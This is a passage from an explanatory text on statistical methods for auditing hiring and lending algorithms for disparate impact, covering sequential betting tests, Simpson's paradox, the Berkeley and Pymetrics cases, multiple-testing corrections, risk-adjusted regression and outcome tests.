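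U.S. federal appeals courts are divided over whether to require practical significance. In a tally Tobia cites, three reject the requirement, six accept it, and three have no clear precedent. Tobia suspects the split is narrower because judges use the term for two questions: whether the gap is large enough to matter, and whether the evidence shows that the practice caused a gap. Nobody objects to asking the second question, so the dispute is about size.

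In *Frazier v. Garrison I.S.D.* (1993), the Fifth Circuit dismissed a gap of 4.5 percentage points on a test that 95% of people passed, because an earlier decision had found 7.1 points insufficient. But at that pass rate, a 4.5-point gap means one group fails at least 1.9 times as often as the other. A percentage-point threshold that seems modest for a test with a 50% pass rate can miss a large difference in failure rates when nearly everyone passes.

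The First Circuit took the opposite view when the Boston case reached it in 2014. It concluded that practical significance is "impossible to define in even a remotely precise manner" (quoted in Maatman and Riley, 2014), which would leave juries without a usable standard and parties unable to predict results. It also refused to let the city use the four-fifths rule as a measure of practical significance. According to a later First Circuit opinion, the court found a disparate impact but sent the case back for the other two steps, on justification and alternatives.

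Stenger (2015) defends a practical significance requirement in *The First Circuit Strikes Out in Jones v. City of Boston*. The main argument for requiring a minimum gap size is that statistical significance depends on sample size, so a large employer can face a case over a gap that would go unnoticed at a small one. Jacobs, Murphy and Silva make this complaint in the title of their article, "Being Big is Worse than Being Bad", which Tobia cites, as do Raghavan and Kim. Being sued is also expensive even for employers that win, because they have to prove that their tests are valid.

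Tobia replies that the statute sets no minimum size for a gap and aims to remove every unnecessary barrier. On this view, size matters at the second step, where the employer justifies its practice. An employer can justify even a small gap only by showing that its test is useful. This is persuasive in principle, especially for a model used on a large scale. A gap of three percentage points among 10,000 Black applicants means 300 fewer selections than at the White rate. But Tobia's approach does not answer the complaint about cost, since any detectable gap could still force an employer to defend its test.

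Raghavan and Kim take a middle position. They observe that courts in practice weigh the size of a gap and its statistical significance together, without a fixed formula, and recommend the same for algorithms. Watkins and Chen are also wary of fixed thresholds, but they mainly object to programmers taking the 0.8 threshold from employment law without its exceptions. They want computer scientists to stop calling the ratio "disparate impact", because users may think they have done a legal analysis.

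An auditor who needs a definite answer can set a minimum gap in advance and test whether the true gap exceeds it. For selection rates of 60% and 57% with 10,000 people per group, the 95% interval for the difference runs from 1.6 to 4.4 percentage points. The gap is clearly above a minimum of one point and below a minimum of five, but the data are inconclusive for a minimum of two. Choosing the minimum is a value judgement, but this method makes that judgement explicit.

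### Testing a live system again and again

The tests described so far assume the auditor looks at the data once. The 1978 guidelines allow employers to assess adverse impact annually, but a deployed model can go wrong in any month, and an employer may want to know about it before the year ends.

Repeating an ordinary significance test every month produces many false alarms. If a model is even-handed and each month's data are independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 is 46% over twelve months (1 − 0.95¹²) and 84% over three years. Testing all the data accumulated so far wastes less information, and it produces fewer false alarms because successive tests share most of their data. Still, the chance of a false alarm is about 20% after twelve tests, and it approaches certainty if the auditor keeps testing indefinitely.

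The simplest remedy is to divide the significance level by the number of tests, so that each month's p-value has to fall below 0.05/12, or about 0.004. But the auditor has to fix the number of tests in advance, and each test becomes less likely to detect a real gap.

A *sequential test* lets the auditor look after every decision and stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, built one around an imaginary gambler who bets that the model is unfair. The gambler starts with $1 and chooses a stake λ before seeing the next pair of decisions, one from each group. After the pair, the gambler's wealth K becomes

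Kₜ = Kₜ₋₁ × [ 1 + λₜ(Y₀ − Y₁) ]

where Y₀ is 1 if the model selected the White applicant and 0 if it did not, and Y₁ is the same for the Black applicant. With a stake of 0.2, the gambler gains 20% when the model selects only the White applicant, loses 20% when it selects only the Black applicant, and otherwise breaks even. A negative stake bets on the opposite gap.

If the true rates are equal, no choice of stakes can make the gambler's wealth grow on average. Ville's inequality then implies that the probability of the initial $1 ever growing to $1/α is at most α. If the auditor raises the alarm when the $1 has grown to $20, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 5% over the system's whole life, however often anyone checks.

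In the running example, with selection rates of 30% and 21%, the model selects only the White applicant in 23.7% of random pairs and only the Black applicant in 14.7%. With a constant stake of 0.2, the gambler's wealth would grow by about 1% per pair and reach $20 after roughly 290 pairs. An auditor does not know the gap in advance, so the method adjusts the stake after each pair based on the results so far. If the gap is half as large, detection takes roughly four times as long.

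Chugg and colleagues used data on credit defaults, incomes and health insurance to compare their betting test with permutation tests, which shuffle the group labels many times to see how large a gap chance would produce. Running an uncorrected permutation test on each new batch of data detected gaps faster than the betting test in a few cases, but only with a false alarm rate above 50%. When they corrected for repeated testing by halving the significance level with every batch, the permutation test became slower than the betting test. They also replaced a fair model with an unfair one after 400 steps, and the betting test detected the change without losing its guarantee. The betting test may miss a gap that opens briefly and then closes.

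The betting test will eventually detect any lasting gap, however small, so auditors who monitor continuously can hardly avoid asking whether a gap is large enough to matter in practice. The test can allow a tolerance, such as five percentage points, by subtracting it from the observed difference in each bet. The gambler then splits the money between two games, one for each direction of the gap. A tolerance increases the amount of data needed. A nine-point gap exceeds a five-point tolerance by only four points, so detecting it takes roughly five times as long as it would with no tolerance.

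Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026) measured how much data an audit with a tolerance can require in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*. Their auditor queried models that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, and could conclude either that the gap between men and women exceeded five points or that it did not. The betting test can only reach the first conclusion. With a true gap of 17 points, the auditor reached a verdict after about 200 queries on average. With a gap of nine points, it took more than 2,300, and more than a quarter of the runs reached the 4,000-query limit without a verdict. Among people who actually earned more than $50,000, one model had a gap of 7.5 points, and 80% of its runs were inconclusive.

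Their stopping thresholds also lack the betting test's guarantee against false alarms. In two of 20 runs, the auditor wrongly flagged a model with a gap of less than one point. Twenty runs are too few to estimate the error rate well, but a regulator who wants a firm limit on false accusations would need a method with that guarantee.

A monitor that compares only two large groups can also miss harm to a small one, such as older Black women. *E-FairDrift* (2026) identifies many subgroups from the model's signals, such as its confidence. It runs a betting-style test for each subgroup and limits the expected share of its alarms that are false. It raised no alarms in 30 simulated data streams without a shift, though the false alarm rate could still be as high as one stream in ten. It detected medium-severity harmful shifts in 53% of streams and severe ones in 77%, so the absence of an alarm is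 weak evidence that no subgroup is being harmed.

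## Pooling or splitting the data: Simpson's paradox

The tests described so far compare two groups in a single table of counts. Most employers fill more than one job, so an auditor can make one table for the whole company or a separate table for each job, and the two approaches can give opposite answers.

Suppose a company uses a model to screen applicants for an easy job and a hard one.

| Job | Black applicants selected | White applicants selected | Black rate | White rate |
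|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 560 of 800 | 160 of 200 | 70% | 80% |
| Hard | 40 of 200 | 240 of 800 | 20% | 30% |
| Both | 600 of 1,000 | 400 of 1,000 | 60% | 40% |

Black applicants do worse by ten percentage points in each job, and both gaps are statistically significant (z = 2.8 for each). In the pooled data they are 20 points ahead, with z = 8.9 in the other direction. This reversal is an example of *Simpson's paradox*, in which a gap appears in every part of the data but vanishes or reverses in the pooled data. An auditor who saw only the bottom row would report an impact ratio of 0.67 for White applicants.

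The reversal happens because a group's pooled rate is an average of its rates in the separate jobs, weighted by where its members applied:

Black applicants: 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 20% = 60%

White applicants: 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 30% = 40%

Most Black applicants applied for the job that was easier to get, and most White applicants applied for the one that was harder to get. Pooling can reverse a gap that runs the same way in every job only if the groups apply to the jobs in different proportions and the jobs differ in how hard they are to get.

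An auditor who wants a single figure for the company can compare people within each job first and add up the results afterwards. The model selected 72% of all applicants for the easy job, so equal treatment would lead one to expect 576 Black selections out of 800, and there were 560. For the hard job one would expect 56, and there were 40. The total shortfall is 32. The Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel test compares such a total with the variation that chance would produce:

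z = Σ(O − E) / √( Σ [ B × W × S × R / (N²(N − 1)) ] )

For each job, O and E are the observed and expected numbers of Black selections, B and W are the numbers of Black and White applicants, S and R are the numbers selected and rejected, and N is the number of applicants. The z statistic is −4.0, giving a p-value of about 7 in 100,000. Naive pooling made this shortfall of 32 Black selections look like a surplus of 100.

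### Opposite gaps that cancel

Pooling can also hide gaps that run in opposite directions. Suppose 500 Black and 500 White people apply for a warehouse job, and the same numbers apply for a finance job. The model selects 300 Black and 200 White applicants for the warehouse job, and 200 Black and 300 White applicants for the finance job. The impact ratio is 0.67 in both jobs, with White applicants at a disadvantage for the warehouse job and Black applicants at a disadvantage for the finance job. When the two jobs are pooled, each group has a selection rate of 50%.

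This kind of masking has a different cause from Simpson's paradox. The two groups applied to the jobs in the same proportions, and the jobs are equally hard to get, so the pooled figure is an accurate average of two large, opposite gaps. The within-job test also misses the problem, because a surplus of 50 Black selections in the warehouse offsets a shortfall of 50 in finance. An auditor can find the problem only by looking at each job separately.

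Researchers sometimes use the name "Simpson's paradox" for masking as well. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) examined whether training a language model to be fairer about one attribute makes it less fair about others. The pooled results showed no such harm, but in ambiguous contexts the models got worse on physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability. The study calls this Simpson's paradox, but it is closer to masking because the harm is confined to some contexts.

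### Graduate admissions at Berkeley

The classic example of Simpson's paradox is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley. For autumn 1973, the university admitted about 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, an impact ratio of 0.78. In *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions*, Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell analysed all 12,763 applications and calculated that the university had admitted 277 fewer women than it would have at equal rates, a shortfall far larger than chance could explain.

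Faculty in each department largely decided whom to admit, so the researchers looked for the departments responsible. Of the 85 they could test, only four had a statistically significant gap against women, and together these four admitted 26 fewer women than expected. Six had a significant gap against men and together admitted 64 fewer men than expected. The departmental gaps did not account for the overall shortfall of 277 women.

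Women and men had applied to different departments. Almost two-thirds of the applicants to English were women, compared with 2% in mechanical engineering, and the departments that attracted women were generally harder to get into. The researchers calculated how many women each department would be expected to admit and added up the results, which gave 1,433. The university had admitted 1,493, a surplus of 60 women with a p-value of 0.003. In the four previous years, the difference never exceeded 25 women in either direction and was never significant. Bickel and colleagues warned that such small overall differences did not rule out bias in individual departments, since a bias against women in one could have cancelled a bias against men in another.

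The Refsmmat Report's *Simpson's Paradox and Statistical Urban Legends* (2016) found no trace of a lawsuit against the university over the figures, although many textbooks mention one. It points to an interview in which Bickel said only that an associate dean had feared a lawsuit. However, Bickel and colleagues thought federal regulators would have felt justified in withholding research money because of the pooled figures, which would also have hurt the women who depended on that money.

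### One vendor and 1,746 positions

A vendor of hiring software may build models for hundreds of employers, so an audit that pools its results can combine largely unrelated decisions. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, analysed 4,197,168 applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, all screened by Pymetrics between December 2018 and December 2022. Applicants play 12 or 16 short online games that measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. Pymetrics trains each client's model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role from random people in the Pymetrics database. The model gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and the researchers counted a score above 0.5 as a recommendation.

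Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of White applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. Chance cannot explain the gap, because Black applicants submitted more than 150,000 applications. But the researchers required both a significant gap and a ratio below 0.8 to count it as adverse impact.

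Pymetrics' own researchers had earlier reported a similarly reassuring average Black-White ratio of 0.93 across 60 models and about 400,000 candidates, with a standard deviation of 0.10. If the ratios were roughly normally distributed, about one in ten would have been below 0.8, so there could still have been serious gaps at some employers.

Bommasani and colleagues tested each position separately. They left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had stated their race, and compared each group with the most recommended group at that position. The last column shows what remained after correcting for the number of tests.

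| Group | Positions tested | Adverse impact, uncorrected | Adverse impact, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) |
| Asian | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) |
| Hispanic | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) |
| White | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) |

The 82 positions with adverse impact against Black applicants received 25.87% of Black applicants' applications, and 30.70% of Black applicants applied to at least one of these positions. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a summary by the same researchers, mistakenly gives 26% as the share of Black applicants rather than the share of their applications.

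The 82 flagged positions made up a tenth of the positions but received a quarter of the applications, partly because gaps are easier to detect where more people apply. They received an average of about 490 applications from Black applicants, compared with at most about 200 across all tested positions. At a position with 30 Black applicants and very many White ones, a test would have only about a one in four chance of detecting a true gap between 58% and 46%, a ratio of 0.8. The positions that were not flagged therefore include some with too little data to tell whether a gap existed.

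Even pooling by occupation hid most of the adverse impact. For computing and mathematical jobs, the average impact ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, but 15 of the 48 positions showed adverse impact before correction and eight did afterwards. Architecture and engineering was the only group where the average fell below 0.8, to 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants, and those averages cover only eight and ten positions, respectively.

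Bana, one of the researchers, explained why the pooled figures looked so much better by describing a model that selects too many members of a group for warehouse jobs and too few for finance jobs. She said this was roughly the pattern they found (interview with Smith, 2026, in *Q&A*). But the table suggests that opposite gaps cancelling out is at most part of the explanation, since only four positions showed adverse impact against White applicants after correction. Dilution probably matters more. If a quarter of a group's applications go to positions with large gaps and the rest to positions with small ones, the average gap will be modest.

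Dilution does not fully explain the result either. The researchers calculated that 11,513 more applications from Black applicants would have succeeded if Black applicants to the 82 positions had been recommended at the rate of the most recommended group. That would have raised the pooled Black rate by 7.45 points to about 60%, above the White rate of 58.3%. Black applicants must therefore have had some advantage elsewhere in the data. They may have applied more often to positions with high recommendation rates, as in Simpson's paradox, or had small advantages at many other positions. The published figures do not separate these possibilities.

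The study covers one vendor, whose games differ from résumé screening. It has no independent measure of how good the applicants were or how well the models predicted performance, so it cannot show whether the employers could have justified the gaps or used a fairer model. Some clients sorted applicants into three or five tiers, so a score below 0.5 did not always mean the same thing, and the researchers did not see who was hired. They applied an American standard to a worldwide pool in which 16% of applicants were recorded as living in the United States and 54% had no recorded country. Race was missing for about 60% of applicants. The researchers expect that their count understates the total, because positions with too few known cases dropped out.

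They also found that the same people tended to be rejected repeatedly. Of those who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendation, more than would be expected if the decisions were independent. In an earlier experiment that sent some 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American firms, the rate of total rejection matched the rate expected from independent decisions. Pymetrics stores an applicant's game results for 330 days and reuses them, and positions at different companies shared 42 of its models. The 1,746 positions are therefore not separate experiments, which affects any correction that assumes they are.

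### The cost of splitting

Splitting the data can also mislead. In the running example of an employer with 2,000 White and 1,000 Black applicants, the model's selection rates of 30% and 21% gave a z of 5.2. Suppose the applicants were split among 20 offices, with 100 White and 50 Black applicants at each. If the true rates are 30% and 21% at every office, each office has only about a 20% chance of showing a significant gap. An auditor who tested the offices separately would expect to flag about four of them and might tell the other 16 that they had no problem, although the same model has the same effect at all 20.

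If the model were even-handed instead, false alarms would build up across offices as they do across monthly tests, with a 64% chance of at least one among the 20. Across 772 positions where the model was even-handed, about 39 would have a p-value below 0.05. Chance also tends to put the smallest offices at the top and bottom of a ranking by impact ratio. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), a doctoral thesis, proposes a significance test that adapts to the size of each subgroup.

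Splitting also makes discrimination-hacking easier, because an employer can try one division after another until no gap is significant, and an opponent can do the same to find one that is. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of Barcelona's public employment agency, found that women were 51.5% of the people registered with the agency and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. Splitting the data revealed impact ratios by gender for shortlisting of 0.79 in mid-salary jobs and 0.76 in full-time jobs. The more splits the researchers examined, the more likely they were to find such gaps by chance, but both p-values were below 0.001, so the results would remain significant even after a strict correction for 50 tests.

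### The Benjamini-Hochberg correction

With 772 positions, dividing the significance level by the number of tests would require a p-value below 0.00006 and miss many real gaps. The Benjamini-Hochberg correction is more lenient. It limits the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of flagged positions that are false alarms. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) sets out the procedure for flagging subgroups in three steps:

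1. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the k-th p-value with (k/m) × α, where α is the false discovery rate the auditor will accept, and find the largest k for which the p-value is no greater than this limit.
3. Flag that position and every position with a smaller p-value.

Suppose an auditor tests ten positions with α set at 0.05. The limits then rise in steps of 0.005.

| Rank | p-value | Limit | Within its limit? | Flagged? |
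|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 0.012 | 0.010 | No | Yes |
| 3 | 0.014 | 0.015 | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.020 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.025 | No | No |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.030 | No | No |
| 7 to 10 | above 0.10 | 0.035 to 0.050 | No | No |

The largest rank within its limit is 4, so the auditor flags the first four positions. The second is flagged despite exceeding its own limit, because a position further down the list passes. Without correction, the auditor would have flagged six positions, and with a threshold of 0.05 divided by ten, only one.

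The limits are based on how many small p-values would occur by chance. If all ten positions were even-handed, one would expect 10 × 0.020 = 0.2 of them to have a p-value below 0.020. Four positions actually do, and 0.2 is 5% of four. The more positions have small p-values, the more false alarms the auditor can tolerate among them. If no position has a real gap, every flag is false, and as *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) notes, the false discovery rate is the chance of flagging anything at all.

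In the Pymetrics data, the correction reduced the number of flagged positions for Black applicants from 136 to 82, of which roughly four at most should be false alarms. That limit is only approximate, because the guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positive correlation, and tests that share applicants and models may or may not meet these conditions. The researchers also compared each group with the group that had the highest rate at that position. As with impact ratios, the highest rate is partly luck, so the p-values going into the correction are somewhat too small.

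The correction works only if it covers every test the auditor ran. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) describes an audit tool that applies the correction to all the metrics it computes, up to 90 comparisons in its example, before it produces a report. An auditor who ran 90 tests and corrected for only the ten most interesting would get far too many flags. An auditor could also suppress flags by adding hundreds of tiny positions that could never show a significant gap, which lowers the limits for the large ones. Setting a minimum number of applicants per position in advance makes this harder.

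Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the uncorrected results may be just as relevant to enforcement, because the EEOC can choose to investigate a single employer. That is right if the agency picks the employer for another reason, such as a complaint, but the number of tests matters if it picks the employer because its gap is the largest of 772. Berkeley's worst department for women had a gap that chance alone would produce 69 times in 100,000. But Bickel and colleagues had examined 85 departments, so the probability that at least one would show a gap that large by chance was 5.7%.

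Even a flag that survives correction is only a reason to look closer. In five years of combined Berkeley data, two of 94 departments had clear shortfalls of women. One shortfall probably resulted from a drive to recruit minority students, most of whom turned out to be men.

### Choosing the level

The best way to choose the level of analysis is to look at where the decision is made. Berkeley's departments chose their own students, so admission rates should be compared within departments. Pymetrics built most of its models for particular roles, using data from the client's own staff, and the 1978 guidelines also call for assessing employers job by job. Bommasani and colleagues therefore recommend measuring adverse impact for each position. They point out that the official example for New York's Local Law 144 appears to merge data across positions and even employers.

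The same principle sometimes favours pooling. The employer with 20 offices has made one decision by using the same model and cutoff in all of them, so the auditor should combine the offices when analysing the model's recommendations. If each office's manager then chooses whom to interview, the auditor should analyse those choices separately by office. When several employers share a model, pooling their applicants shows how the model behaves, but each employer's own figures matter for its liability. Splitting the data reduces statistical power, but the auditor can recover most of it by combining the comparisons made within each office or employer, as in the Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel test.

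The auditor also has to ask whether the practice under audit helped create the groups used to split the data. Suppose 1,000 Black and 1,000 White people apply to a company, and its model assigns each applicant to a fast track or a standard track before the company hires anyone.

| Track | Black applicants hired | White applicants hired | Black rate | White rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 100 of 200 | 300 of 600 | 50% | 50% |
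| Standard | 80 of 800 | 40 of 400 | 10% | 10% |
| Both | 180 of 1,000 | 340 of 1,000 | 18% | 34% |

Within each track the impact ratio is exactly 1, and the pooled ratio is 0.53. The pooled figure is the right one here because the model itself sent 60% of White applicants and only 20% of Black applicants to the track where half the applicants were hired. Splitting by track would hide the disparity the audit is supposed to find. The same can happen with any grouping that the company or its software controls, such as job grade, salary band or the vacancies a recommendation system showed each person.

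Bickel and colleagues invented a university whose numbers follow the same pattern. Its department of "machismatics" admits half of the men and half of the women who apply, and its department of "social warfare" admits a third of each, yet the pooled data show about 21 fewer women admitted than expected from the overall admission rate. The applicants chose their departments, so the pooled gap is not evidence that the admissions committees were biased. No statistical test can distinguish the invented university from the company with two tracks, so the auditor has to find out who decided which group each person went into.

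Real cases can fall in between. Women chose which Berkeley departments to apply to, but Bickel and colleagues attributed those choices partly to earlier schooling that had left many women without the mathematics required by the departments that were easier to get into. The departments women favoured were also more crowded and less well funded. To the extent that the university set each department's funding and number of places, that allocation was a separate practice, and the pooled shortfall of 277 women is relevant evidence about it even if every admissions committee was fair.

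## Adjusting for qualifications and comparing error rates

Comparing applicants within each job is the simplest way to adjust for a difference between groups. But applicants for the same job also differ in experience, licences and test scores, and an auditor who split the data by all of these would soon have one person in each cell. A regression can handle many factors at once. For yes-or-no decisions, auditors usually fit a logistic regression such as

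log(odds of selection) = a + b × Black + c₁ × experience + c₂ × test score

where "Black" is 1 for Black applicants and 0 for White ones. Experience and test score are the *controls*. If exp(b) is 0.6, a Black applicant's odds of selection are 60% of the odds for a White applicant with the same experience and score. This assumes the log contains each person's race. With inferred race, adding controls can either shrink or inflate the gap, as *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) found for loan prices.

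### Too few controls, or too many

If the auditor leaves out a legitimate factor that differs between the groups, the race coefficient absorbs its effect (*omitted-variable bias*). In *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2025) studied confidential data on mortgage applications, in which minority applicants tended to have lower credit scores and more debt. Controlling for the risk factors in their data explained most of the gap in denials and left one to two percentage points. Using the recommendations of automated underwriting systems, which do not use race, the researchers showed that lenders had information about risk that these data lacked, and that it explained at least part of the remaining gap.

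Adding every available control creates the opposite problem, *included-variable bias*, because the discrimination can operate through one of the controls. Suppose the hypothetical employer's model gives lower scores to applicants with a long employment gap. A fifth of White applicants and half of Black applicants have such a gap.

| Employment history | White applicants passed | Black applicants passed | White rate | Black rate |
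|---|---|---|---|---|
| No long gap | 576 of 1,600 | 180 of 500 | 36% | 36% |
| Long gap | 24 of 400 | 30 of 500 | 6% | 6% |
| All | 600 of 2,000 | 210 of 1,000 | 30% | 21% |

A regression that controls for employment gaps gives a race coefficient of exactly zero, even though the model's penalty for those gaps produced the nine-point disparity. If people with employment gaps do the job just as well as everyone else, the penalty is unjustified and the control hides the whole problem. If they do it much worse, the control may be appropriate. The coefficient is zero in both cases because the regression contains no information about job performance.

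### Adjusting only for merit

*Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (Jung et al., 2018) proposes *risk-adjusted regression*. The auditor first uses all the recorded information to estimate each applicant's probability of success, such as doing the job well or repaying a loan. The auditor then regresses the decision on race and this estimate alone, so an employment gap counts only to the extent that it predicts performance. If 60% of applicants would do the job well whatever their history, everyone gets the same estimate, and the adjusted rates are still 30% and 21%. Finally, the auditor tests how much the result could change if the decision-maker had information missing from the data.

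The researchers applied the method to 2.2 million pedestrian stops by New York police between 2008 and 2011. They examined the decision to frisk, which has a clear purpose (finding weapons) and a recorded result. Of those they stopped, officers frisked 44% of White pedestrians, 57% of Black pedestrians and 58% of Hispanic pedestrians.

| Method | Odds of a frisk for Black and Hispanic pedestrians, relative to White ones |
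|---|---|
| No controls | about 1.7 |
| Everything recorded before the frisk | about 1.2 |
| Estimated probability of carrying a weapon | about 2 |

Adjusting for risk increased the disparity because stopped White pedestrians were more likely to be carrying a weapon (2.7%, compared with 1.5% for Black and 1.7% for Hispanic pedestrians). The regression with every control estimated a much smaller disparity, partly because it controlled for items such as "furtive movements", which were correlated with race but predicted weapons poorly.

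Jung and colleagues also built an artificial dataset in which race played no direct part in the decision to frisk. At equal risk, the true odds ratios were 1.6 for Black pedestrians and 1.7 for Hispanic ones. The risk-adjusted regression came close to these values, while the regression with every control showed almost no disparity. That result correctly reflected that race was not used directly, so a regression with every control can help in a disparate treatment case, but it badly underestimated the disparate impact.

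Officers may have noticed things they did not record, so the researchers recalculated the disparities assuming that a hidden factor could triple both the odds of a frisk and the odds of finding a weapon. Black and Hispanic pedestrians still faced higher odds of a frisk. To check that this assumption was generous enough, the researchers deleted 20 important variables from the artificial data, and the resulting range still included the true values.

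The method requires a measurable objective, and people may disagree about what the objective is. If police have good reason to frisk more readily in some places, risk is not the only legitimate consideration. Controlling for precinct and type of location left the odds ratio for Black pedestrians at 2.0 and reduced the one for Hispanic pedestrians from 1.9 to 1.6. But controlling for place can hide discrimination if officers apply a lower standard in areas with many minority residents. In hiring, success is usually measured by a supervisor's rating, so if supervisors underrate Black employees, the estimates of merit will be biased in the same way.

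### The outcome test and infra-marginality

The economist Gary Becker proposed the *outcome test*, which needs no controls and compares success rates among the people selected. If a lender's Black borrowers repay more often than its White borrowers, the lender may have required Black applicants to be better credit risks.

The test is weak because it averages over everyone the lender approves, while a double standard affects the least promising of them. The averages can differ between groups even if the lender uses the same cutoff for everyone, a problem known as *infra-marginality*. Suppose 1,000 White and 1,000 Black people apply for loans, and the lender knows each person's true chance of repaying.

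| Chance of repaying | White applicants | Black applicants |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 500 | 200 |
| 70% | 300 | 400 |
| 40% | 200 | 400 |

The lender approves everyone with at least a 70% chance of repaying. Its White borrowers then repay at a rate of (500 × 0.9 + 300 × 0.7) / 800 = 82.5%, and its Black borrowers at 76.7%. The outcome test would suggest that the lender had been stricter with White applicants, although it applied the same threshold to everyone.

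The test can also point the wrong way when the lender does discriminate. Suppose the lender still approves every White applicant with a 70% chance but refuses some Black applicants with the same chance. The White approval rate stays at 80%.

| Black applicants with a 70% chance | Black approval rate | Black repayment rate | White repayment rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All approved | 60% | 76.7% | 82.5% |
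| Half approved | 40% | 80.0% | 82.5% |
| None approved | 20% | 90.0% | 82.5% |

In the middle row, the lender refuses 200 Black applicants who are as creditworthy as White applicants it approves, but the outcome test still suggests bias against White applicants. The lender would have to refuse more than 280 of the 400 before the test suggested bias against Black applicants.

In *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016) used data on 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina to show that outcome tests can mislead in practice as well as in theory. Their solution, the threshold test, estimates the cutoffs and risk distributions together, but its results depend on the shapes it assumes for those distributions.

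*A simple, statistically robust test of discrimination* (Gaebler and Goel, 2025) offers a simpler remedy, the robust outcome test, which flags discrimination against a group only if its members are approved less often and repay more often. In the table, only the last row meets both conditions.

Suppose the cutoff for Black applicants is no higher than the cutoff for White applicants. If Black applicants are generally better risks, the lender will approve at least as large a share of them. If they are generally worse risks, those it approves will repay no more often than White borrowers. So if the lender approves a smaller share of Black applicants, and those it approves repay more often, it must be using a higher cutoff for them.

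This argument assumes the *monotone likelihood ratio property*, which means that as the chance of repaying rises, each group's share of the applicants moves in only one direction. The hypothetical lender's applicants satisfy it, since 67% of those with a 40% chance are Black, compared with 57% at 70% and 29% at 90%. The assumption can fail if good and bad risks are easier to tell apart in one group. In a counterexample from Gaebler and Goel (2024), an earlier version of the paper, a lender uses a cutoff of 50% for everyone. It approves 50% of one group, with a repayment rate of 62%, and 38% of the other, with a repayment rate of 67%, so the robust test wrongly flags discrimination against the second group. A lender with detailed credit files for one group and thin files for another could produce this pattern.

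Gaebler and Goel found that the assumption held approximately in data on lending, bail, police searches and law school admissions. In simulations based on those data, the robust test's conclusive results were nearly always right. They then applied the test to 2.8 million stops by 56 Californian police agencies in 2022, looking for groups that officers searched more often but less successfully. It indicated discrimination against Black people at 33 agencies and against Hispanic people at 32, and was inconclusive for nearly all the others. The ordinary outcome test suggested that about a third of the agencies had discriminated against White people. An inconclusive result does not rule out discrimination, because the robust test can miss substantial discrimination when one group has higher average risk, as the middle row of the lending table shows. The robust test also does not measure the size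 of any discrimination.

A deployed model usually applies the same cutoff score to everyone, but this can still hold one group to a higher standard if the model underestimates that group's chances of repaying. An auditor who has the scores can check for this by comparing repayment rates across groups among applicants who scored just above the cutoff. This avoids most of the infra-marginality problem, although there may be few such applicants.

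### Why error rates conflict

A score is *calibrated* if people with the same score succeed equally often in every group. The hypothetical lender's scores are perfectly calibrated because they are the true chances of success. Its error rates still differ greatly between groups, even though it uses the same 70% cutoff for everyone.

| | White applicants | Black applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay if approved (the *base rate*) | 74% | 62% |
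| Refused, of those who would repay | 80 of 740 (11%) | 160 of 620 (26%) |
| Approved, of those who would default | 140 of 260 (54%) | 140 of 380 (37%) |

To reduce the rate of mistaken refusals for Black applicants to 11%, the lender would have to approve about 230 Black applicants who each have a 40% chance of repaying, and about 140 of them would default. It would still refuse every White applicant with the same chance, which would expose it to a claim of disparate treatment.

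Better modelling can reduce the conflict but rarely removes it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out an identity that Chouldechova published in 2017, which in terms of lending is

f = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m)

Here p is the base rate, v is the share of approved borrowers who repay, m is the share of would-be repayers whom the lender refuses, and f is the share of would-be defaulters whom it approves. If v is 80% and m is 20% in both groups, f is 57% in the group with a base rate of 74% and 33% in the group with a base rate of 62%. The two groups can have the same v, m and f only if their base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect.

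In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved that a similar conflict exists for scores themselves. They also showed that calibration rules out equal average scores when base rates differ, because a group's average calibrated score equals its base rate.

An auditor must therefore decide which errors matter most. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests that this depends on the decision. Missed cases may matter most when a screening test only triggers a closer look, while the worst error in a detention decision is holding someone who would not have offended. However, unequal error rates are weak evidence of a double standard. The hypothetical lender mistakenly refuses more Black applicants because more of them have a 40% chance, so infra-marginality affects error rates as well as the outcome test. *Fairness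 in machine learning* (2020) argues on philosophical grounds against requiring equal false positive rates.

### The people the model rejected

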